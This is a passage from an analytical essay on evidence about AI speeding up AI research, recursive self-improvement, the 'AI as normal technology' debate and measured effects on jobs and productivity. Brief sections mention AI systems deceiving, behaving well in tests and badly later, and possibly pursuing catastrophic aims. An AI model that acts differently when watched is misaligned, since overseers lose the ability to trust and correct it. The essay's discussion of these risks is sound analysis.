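| 1.32 | Half | 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Half | 2/3 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 2 | Half | 1/3 | 3 | 27 |

The 1.72 comes from crediting AI with 80% of the extra pace in METR's main estimate, and the 1.32 comes from doing the same with the estimate for all developers. The bottom row assumes that experiments matter twice as much as labour. That would require 27 times the labour, which is hard to believe. If computation is that important, AI probably did not cause the whole doubling.

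Cotra raises her estimate for today to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so labour has to grow faster to sustain the new pace. She means that every researcher works ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way.

As support, Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. That figure comes from informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Taken literally, that means six people with agents are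 worth about ten without them, a much smaller speed-up of about 1.7 times. The two companies asked different questions, so neither result refutes the other, but the Anthropic figure is only weak support for Cotra's estimate of 10.

Anthropic's own record of automation is a better test. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades how much of the company's research AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026. Claude studied how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous. "Leading" means doing most of a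 task from a broad request while a person supervises.

The index weights tasks by human working time. Even if the 26% led by Claude took people no time at all, researchers would have to do the other 74% of the work 7.4 times as fast to be ten times as fast overall, or about three times as fast to be four times as fast overall. A threefold speed-up is believable for work in which AI collaborates, but more than sevenfold seems hard to achieve when that work still includes meetings, decisions and waiting for results. Claude's share may have grown by October, and Claude's grading could be wrong in either direction. Still, the lower part of Cotra's range fits Anthropic's record better than her estimate of ten.

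Other measures of output are inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing capacity had also grown.

### Low reliability and faster research

OpenAI's success rates and METR's assessment of Anthropic measure different things, and both can be right. An agent does not have to be reliable to save time. If it completes a task with probability p, the task would take a person t hours, and asking for the work and checking it take c hours, then delegating saves time on average whenever

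p × t > c

An agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks saves a researcher time on average if asking and checking take less than about 83 minutes per task. Agents also work in parallel, and in October they ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per OpenAI researcher per day. A researcher who tries ten ideas and gets five working experiments has made more progress than one who had time to try only two.

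The two sets of findings have different implications for what comes next. A company can speed up its researchers with agents that fail half the time, but it cannot do without the researchers until the agents can also find their own failures and choose worthwhile projects. METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers there described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

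### Evidence on recursive self-improvement

AI could eventually speed up AI research so much that each new model shortens the work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Cotra writes that simply extrapolating the present acceleration, with its effects compounding, implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. A one-off improvement in tools could also double the pace, so a doubling does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement has begun.

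In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three steps. Better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even when computation is limited, and that effort has to produce better models. He thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger, because a moderate gain in capability led to a large increase in useful labour. He is less sure that labour can keep increasing total effort. A doubling of pace rules out the view that a lack of computation would block any gain from extra labour, but the shortage could still become severe later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so progress might slow if developers could not keep scaling up.

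Davidson therefore greatly revised his view of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately revised his view of whether progress will then explode. That seems a sensible reading of METR's result, although nostalgebraist's explanation would weaken the case for the larger revision too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

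The companies are planning for continued progress. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is still far from dependable on its own, with a 35% success rate on unassisted tasks of four to eight hours.

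Anthropic's scores over the next year should help distinguish between these explanations. If late reasoning training caused the speed-up, the scores should keep rising at the new, faster rate. If AI is improving AI in a feedback loop, that rate should keep increasing, even while training computation grows at its old rate. Outsiders could tell sooner if Anthropic published the scores of unreleased models when staff first got access to them.

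## The case that AI is a normal technology, and the objections

Faster research at an AI company doesn't help a hospital or a law firm until somebody builds the better models into a product, people learn to use it and the organisation adapts. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how slowly these steps have usually gone. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how people should treat it. A reader can accept one of these and reject another, for example by agreeing that AI is a tool today but doubting that it will stay one.

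Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will take decades even if AI keeps improving. Their median outcome is a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and they decline to guess what comes after it.

### Four stages between invention and effect

Standard accounts of how technologies spread distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor use four stages: new methods, products built on them, early use, and adaptation, in which organisations, laws and habits change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage a measure and some limits on its speed:

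| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd onto the same ideas |
| Products | Studies of uplift | Turning a capable model into a dependable product |
| Early use | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

A law firm can illustrate all four. LLMs can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different. A developer has to build a product that searches real case law, does not invent citations and keeps clients' files confidential. Lawyers then try it, probably first to summarise, translate and search documents for evidence, where mistakes are fairly easy to catch. They take longer to trust it with legal argument, where deciding what counts as a mistake may require judgement.

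Adaptation is the slowest stage because the firm cannot complete it alone. Suppose the firm charges $400 an hour, and AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to two. The fee falls from $4,000 to $800 unless the firm changes how it charges. The firm also needs a new way to train junior lawyers, who used to learn by doing such reviews, and courts and insurers have to settle who pays for an AI system's mistakes. Society may gain less than the firm does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition between opposing sides to use up some of the benefit, because people file more lawsuits when suing is cheaper, and the other side then needs more lawyers too.

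Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to go slowly, because they need experience from real use to improve the product and can only gather it safely a little at a time. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that these tools often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because unusual situations kept arising on the road.

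### What happened when factories bought electric motors

The main precedent for this argument is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in a 1990 article. Inventors had a working light bulb in 1879. Yet by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

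In a steam-powered factory, a large engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. When owners first bought electric motors, many kept the shafts and belts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that it seldom paid to replace a factory that still worked. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small plants.

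The big gains came in the 1920s, when firms gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Firms could also alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by 0.2% a year in the previous decade. In the 1920s it grew by 5.3% a year, enough to raise output from the same inputs by about 68% over ten years.

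This history supports the claim that a new technology brings modest gains while the organisation around it stays the same. It is a much weaker guide to how long AI will take, because some of the delay before the productivity surge of the 1920s, and some of the surge itself, had little to do with electric motors. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade before, and firms were investing heavily in new plants.

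Countries that electrified later also did so faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as America's. Japan had overtaken the United States by 1930. The 40 years that Narayanan cites for factories is therefore roughly how long the pioneers needed to find out what worked. A firm that copies another firm's AI workflow might need far less time. But fast adoption of electricity did not guarantee large productivity gains. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, perhaps partly because Britain had fewer workers with a secondary education.

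Another difference is that factory owners had to scrap expensive machinery to switch to electric motors, whereas most AI products run on computers that firms already own. LLMs also help with AI research, while electric motors did little to speed up the invention of better motors. For this reason, *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) considers another possible comparison, the microscope, a tool that helps people make further discoveries.

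The personal computer may be a closer parallel for AI than the electric motor. David and Wright describe how firms first used computers in ways that required the least reorganisation. Computers helped managers produce more and better-looking reports, but did little to change how groups worked together. Many firms have started with AI similarly. David and Wright warn, however, that we can conclude from history only that it is too early to be disappointed in a technology, not that productivity will surge or when. Forecasters also need to account for the decade of very fast change that followed electrification's slow start.

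### Why better scores may not mean usable agents

Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a product is useful, partly because tests usually measure how often an AI system succeeds and ignore how it fails. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. It might complete the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, in which case a firm can give it those tasks. Or it might fail at any task 30% of the time without warning, in which case a firm that ran one task every working day would get through only 17% of weeks without a failure.

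His team measured this kind of consistency and three other aspects of reliability: whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell if it has succeeded, and whether people can recover from its failures. They tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, all before GPT-6. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Agents may be more reliable at software tasks. In METR's repeated tests, they usually either always succeeded or always failed at a given task, which is closer to the useful kind of 70%.

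Narayanan draws a rule of thumb from these results, which is that current agents can combine only two of three features: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and running without supervision. A coding assistant can be general-purpose and do high-stakes work because a programmer checks it, while an autopilot can do high-stakes work unsupervised because it is built for that task alone.

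He also divides professional work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. In software, execution means writing and debugging code, which he estimates was about a third of the work even before AI. If AI makes that third ten times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes only

1 / (2/3 + 1/30) ≈ 1.4 times faster

Even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. This explains well why impressive coding agents have not had a larger effect on software companies, but it holds only while AI cannot help with the other two thirds of the job. Agents already write tests, which Narayanan counts as part of delivery. If AI halved the time for deciding and delivering as well, the job would become 2.7 times faster. Narayanan thinks those parts are growing instead, because somebody has to understand and take responsibility for all the extra code.

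### Who stays in control

Narayanan expects future office workers to mostly specify and check work, and compares them to crane operators, who control the crane but do none of the lifting. He and Kapoor argue that what people can do depends far more on their learning and tools than on their biology. On this view, better AI also makes people more capable, so the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

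Chess is an awkward precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is not normal technology* points out that Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer after losing to Deep Blue, but that by about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but reply that few real tasks are like chess. The critic's best counterexample is predicting protein structure, where AlphaFold far surpassed people even though human slowness was not the main obstacle. Nobody knows in how many other tasks AI could far surpass people for reasons other than speed.

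Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary business caution to keep AI under control. They argue that firms will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and that a poorly controlled system will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. Critics answer that companies in a race may accept mistakes to move faster, and that a system might behave well in every minor test and badly later. In the keynote, Narayanan argued on more political grounds that governments should prevent a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people, because it would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved well. Human control is therefore partly a forecast and partly a goal that people could fail to achieve.

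Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning strong institutions and defences that limit the damage from any source, over drastic restrictions on who may develop powerful AI. They think restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and make the shock more sudden when the technology spread anyway. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty and help AI spread, for example by funding training and open data. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, understood them to mean that new safety laws aimed at general AI would be premature.

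### The guide and the common ground

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that a long chain of causes connects better AI to its effects on society, with many points at which people can intervene. Some readers had become more sympathetic to this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a misunderstanding, because their forecast of slow effects never assumed that AI would stop improving. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their view.

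Two months later they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with three people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), both groups agreed that AI would remain a mostly normal, tool-like technology unless "strong AGI" arrived. They expected AI to approach the maximum scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks, and to remain unsuitable where errors are intolerable, until at least 2029.

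Both expectations look right so far. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 has reached 100%, while none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. Because both sides share these expectations, high scores alongside clumsy office work cannot settle the larger dispute. AI 2027 predicts a radical transformation within a decade, with the sharpest acceleration when AI automates AI research.

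### Self-improvement and the milestone argument

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, centred his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on self-improvement. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make the limits they claim it faces irrelevant. An AI company can run such a loop on its own computers, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this difference with Waymo's cars, which improved through painstaking trials on real roads, and AlphaZero, which improved very quickly by playing against itself.

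In June 2026, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* gave this objection more weight. It reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and argued that the trend pointed, though not inevitably, towards a system able to design its own successor. In one experiment, described in the newsletter *6/4*, Anthropic took records of research sessions in which a researcher had made a mistake, cut them off before the mistake and asked Claude models what to do next. In 64% of cases, the Mythos model chose a better next step than the researcher had. Because Anthropic picked only sessions with mistakes, the result shows that the model can often avoid known errors but doesn't show that it has better judgement overall.

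Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory. They added in a footnote that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Narayanan kept this exception in his keynote in Seoul on 9 July 2026, holding that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes future effects very different from past ones.

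He nevertheless argued that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. People often assume that recursive self-improvement would automatically produce general AI and then superintelligence. Narayanan separates four developments, none of which guarantees the others:

- Recursive self-improvement could mean that an LLM proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. It could also mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He thinks the modest version could soon make models faster and cheaper, since a program can measure both.
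- Humanlike AI would also need abilities that are hard to measure, such as creativity. He thinks it is still a long way off.
- Economically transformative AI needs no further breakthrough. Today's models already have the potential, but reliability, regulation, connections to existing software and professionals' unwritten knowledge stand in the way, and he expects people to deal with these over decades.
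- Superintelligence would still face limits in the outside world. Testing a new medical treatment can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes an exact weather forecast for next year impossible.

Separating these developments is useful because a company could achieve the modest kind of self-improvement and announce it as the ambitious kind. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it rules out only a sudden loss of all jobs and is consistent with losing a fifth of office jobs over five years. Medical trials also favour the argument, since a new drug needs years of testing whoever designs it, while a translated manual or a tax return does not.

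The claim about creativity has already become harder to defend. Narayanan said that LLMs seemed nowhere close to the great insights of human science, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, AI had solved several famous problems in mathematics and computer science. These results fit his view that AI does best where a program or an expert can check the answer. But finding a proof also takes ideas that checking doesn't supply, and those had to come from the AI or from people.

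METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that invention can speed up even if the other stages do not. They don't show whether better models will shorten those stages too.

### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

Many people take ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months as proof that AI is spreading unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a product without changing how they work. By their account, ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant availability has probably made adoption slightly faster.

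They also question the comparison between how fast people adopted generative AI and personal computers. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs had reached 20% in three years. They point out that PCs were expensive, and that most AI users used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *AI is not normal technology* objects that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons, and that they spread in years instead of decades. It adds that surveys of individuals miss the AI that companies build into their own software.

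That last point matters more now that people use agents. Hours of human use were a reasonable measure of chatbot use, but they are a poor measure of what agents do while their user does something else. At OpenAI, agents already work many more hours a day than the researchers who use them. Few organisations use AI like that yet, but if more do, surveys of users will increasingly understate how much work AI does.

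AI might also do much of the work needed to adopt it. An agent could connect a hospital's old databases, draft new procedures and answer nurses' questions about them. OpenAI already sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and an agent could do part of that job. This would lower two of Narayanan's four barriers, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing software and the lack of access to professional knowledge.

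The reply is that many delays are not caused by a shortage of technical help. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Changing it requires agreement among organisations with different interests, and an AI system that wrote an excellent plan would not have the authority to carry it out. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and governments, but less so for advertising, translation or software, where a new company built around AI could take customers from its rivals without their agreement. Much of the gain from electrification in the 1920s similarly came from new factories.

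### Harm without wide use

A technology can do serious harm before most people use it. The most concrete example in *AI is not normal technology* is one group using AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, gives workers and firms time to adjust, but it would not stop such an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stronger defences against misuse. They are more dismissive of the possibility that AI itself will pursue catastrophic aims, which they call speculative because the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Their critic thinks nuclear war is a better comparison, because the danger depends on many future decisions that nobody can measure today. The critic adds that a small chance of an enormous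 loss still deserves attention.

Resilience is a sensible answer to many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, which companies can often survive and learn from. But it works poorly against a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover. Someone can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow economic change and still favour restricting the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate.

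### What would count against the thesis

The remaining objection is that no evidence could prove the thesis wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find it almost tautological, and they describe its core as a very weak claim. When the AI 2027 team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will be much like 2025, but they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* treats chief executives who hand most big decisions to AI as a problem for the thesis. That example is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people control AI as an operator controls a crane.

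They reply that the future depends on human choices, so a detailed scenario would claim too much. It is a fair reply as far as it goes, but the general idea that better models need time to change society would survive almost any evidence. Their claims about decades, control and the limits of AI are easier to test. Since they do not count breakthroughs in the laboratory as evidence against them, the most useful observations would come from outside it:

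- AI clearly beats teams of trained forecasters at predicting political events, year after year. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not. Professional forecasters and bots tied on Metaculus in the summer of 2026, but a tie is also what one would expect if people were already near the limit of what anyone can predict. A growing lead would be much stronger evidence.
- AI proves better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about them, but changing one's mind in a debate costs nothing.
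- Hospitals or banks let general-purpose agents make high-stakes decisions without supervision before 2029, and insurers cover them on ordinary terms. This would break the rule that an agent can have only two of Narayanan's three properties.
- Companies that leave major decisions to AI regularly outperform those whose managers review them, as happened in chess.
- A large, regulated industry reorganises itself around AI in about five years, or new firms with very few employees take most of its customers.
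- AI research keeps accelerating while computing power grows at its old rate, and the resulting models also improve rapidly at work that no program can check.

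## Measured effects on productivity, jobs and growth

Outside the AI companies, researchers have measured AI's effects on single tasks, on firms and occupations, and on whole economies. The effects are largest in some of the task experiments and weaker across firms and economies. This pattern is consistent with either a powerful technology that spreads slowly or a disappointing one.

### Experiments with programmers

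METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it was making them faster. The result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's agents.

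A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. The intervals for both estimates include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

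By then the experiment was missing much of the work on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided, and AI saves 75% of the time on three and 5% on the other seven. AI then saves 26% of the time overall, but if the developer submits only the last seven tasks, the trial will record a saving of 5%.

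Other developers declined to take part, possibly in part because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some ran agents in the background while working on something else, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

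In November 2026 METR tried a design that avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving every participant the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

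Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the figure of 1.8 is the gain from replacing a model released in February 2026 with one released in June. It does not show how either group would have done without AI. Multiplying it by the estimates from the earlier trials would be a mistake because the work was different. The task also suits these models better than most research does, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

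A real speed-up in reaching a fixed result can also come with little improvement in the final result. If the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all of its progress in the first four hours, a slightly better model could pass that group's final result in half the time, but the Fable 5 group's script might still end up hardly any faster.

Surveys of workers give larger numbers. In May 2026 METR published answers from 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and its first trial gives good reason for doubt. The survey improved on earlier ones by asking about value separately from speed. For example, an analyst might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20. She is 20 times as fast at that task, but if she would never have spent 20 hours on it, the dashboard may be worth closer to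 an ordinary hour of work to her team.

### Experiments in other work

The strongest evidence from office work is older and comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which studied a company that gradually gave its customer-support staff an assistant that suggested replies. Across 5,172 workers, problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the best workers got only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant used an early language model, so a current one might help more.

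However, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from 2026, reports that help from AI made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. A trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and the models were already old when the results appeared. Still, much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in handling materials, and written advice may be of limited use for that.

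These experiments cover only a small part of the economy, and they measure what happens when workers get a tool for a particular purpose, which most firms have not yet provided.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, the share using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, slightly above the average despite the sector's reputation for lagging.

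Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys and found that about 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. Among firms with five to nine employees, the October figure was 21.1%.

The wording of the question greatly affects the share of firms that report using AI. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about any business function, the share jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, with a note that this used to be called AI. This change could cause another break in the series.

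Counts of users exaggerate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Gallup also found wide but light use among American workers.

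Simple arithmetic shows what such light use can achieve. Suppose half of all workers use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and it doubles their speed during those hours. Each user gets an extra 1.5 hours' worth of work done, so output per hour across the whole workforce rises by

0.5 × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 1.9%

Spread over the three years it took to reach that level of use, this gain would be about 0.6% a year. That would be valuable for a national economy, but it is small enough to be hidden by normal variation in the statistics. The calculation excludes work that agents do unattended.

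Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, similarly found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

### Jobs for young workers

Firms do not report large effects on jobs either. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, according to Tabarrok, 2.3% of respondents said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% said it had not changed. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

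Payroll records can show effects that managers may not attribute to AI, such as a decision not to replace a junior employee. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work an LLM could help with or do, using ratings that another team had produced with GPT-4.

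Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The main result comes from dividing one by the other:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025 and has widened as models have improved. Older workers show no comparable gap. The difference comes from hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

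Young people's employment fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people commonly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they commonly work on tasks with it. This is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible for the decline, because rising interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

Education is the most serious competing explanation. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have fared badly in recent years for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with various adjustments. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

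| Adjustment | Gap in growth, ages 22–25 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it statistically uncertain. But the adjustment may remove part of the effect it is meant to measure, because AI may affect graduates by doing what they learned at university. A similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree. However, exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what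 AI caused.

### Why other studies find little

Several other studies have found no clear effect on employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that regularly checks American labour statistics for effects of AI, found no clear link between AI use and employment in its analysis of 14 October 2026.

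In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people who had just left university in the summer of 2026, a group whose employment seemed most likely to be affected by AI. Unemployment in this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate was still not significantly higher than in previous years.

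Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a study of the whole labour market could easily miss the job losses among young workers in the ADP data. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in that data, so an 11% decline in those occupations removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of all workers, so the loss was about 0.6% of total employment over three and a half years. Growth elsewhere more than made up for this, and total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% over the period.

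Unemployment also measures something different from the number of young programmers. A graduate who can't find a software job and works in a restaurant instead is missing from the count of young programmers but is not unemployed. A national survey also includes few recent graduates, so a modest rise in their unemployment may not be distinguishable from chance.

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours barely differed from what would be expected without chatbots. The estimates in the 2025 version of the paper rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

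The Danish findings are strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on the pay and hours of people already in work, but much weaker evidence about people whom firms never hired. The data also end before agents became common, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's. The Danish and American findings can both be right if AI has so far changed whom firms recruit more than what they pay existing staff.

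AI can reduce the number of beginners a firm needs even when it makes them more productive. In customer support, AI helped inexperienced workers most. If each new employee handles 30% more questions and demand stays the same, the firm can do the same work with 77 beginners instead of 100.

More recent reports suggest looking for AI's effects in hiring. Richardson, of ADP Research, reported that employment fell by 0.2% in highly exposed occupations in the year to June 2026 but grew by 0.6% in the least exposed. Irwin and Brown (2026) argue in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. The November jobs report fits that description. Gould noted in *A weakening labor market* that the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month while unemployment fell to 4.0%. But hiring has slowed across occupations and age groups since 2022, including in work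 that AI hardly affects, so most of the slowdown must have other causes.

### Productivity and the investment boom

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* places that at the low end of the range for the past two years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports growth in that quarter alone, converted to an annual rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, which means that it grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the three quarters before. Quarterly figures often vary this much, so the yearly figure is the better guide.

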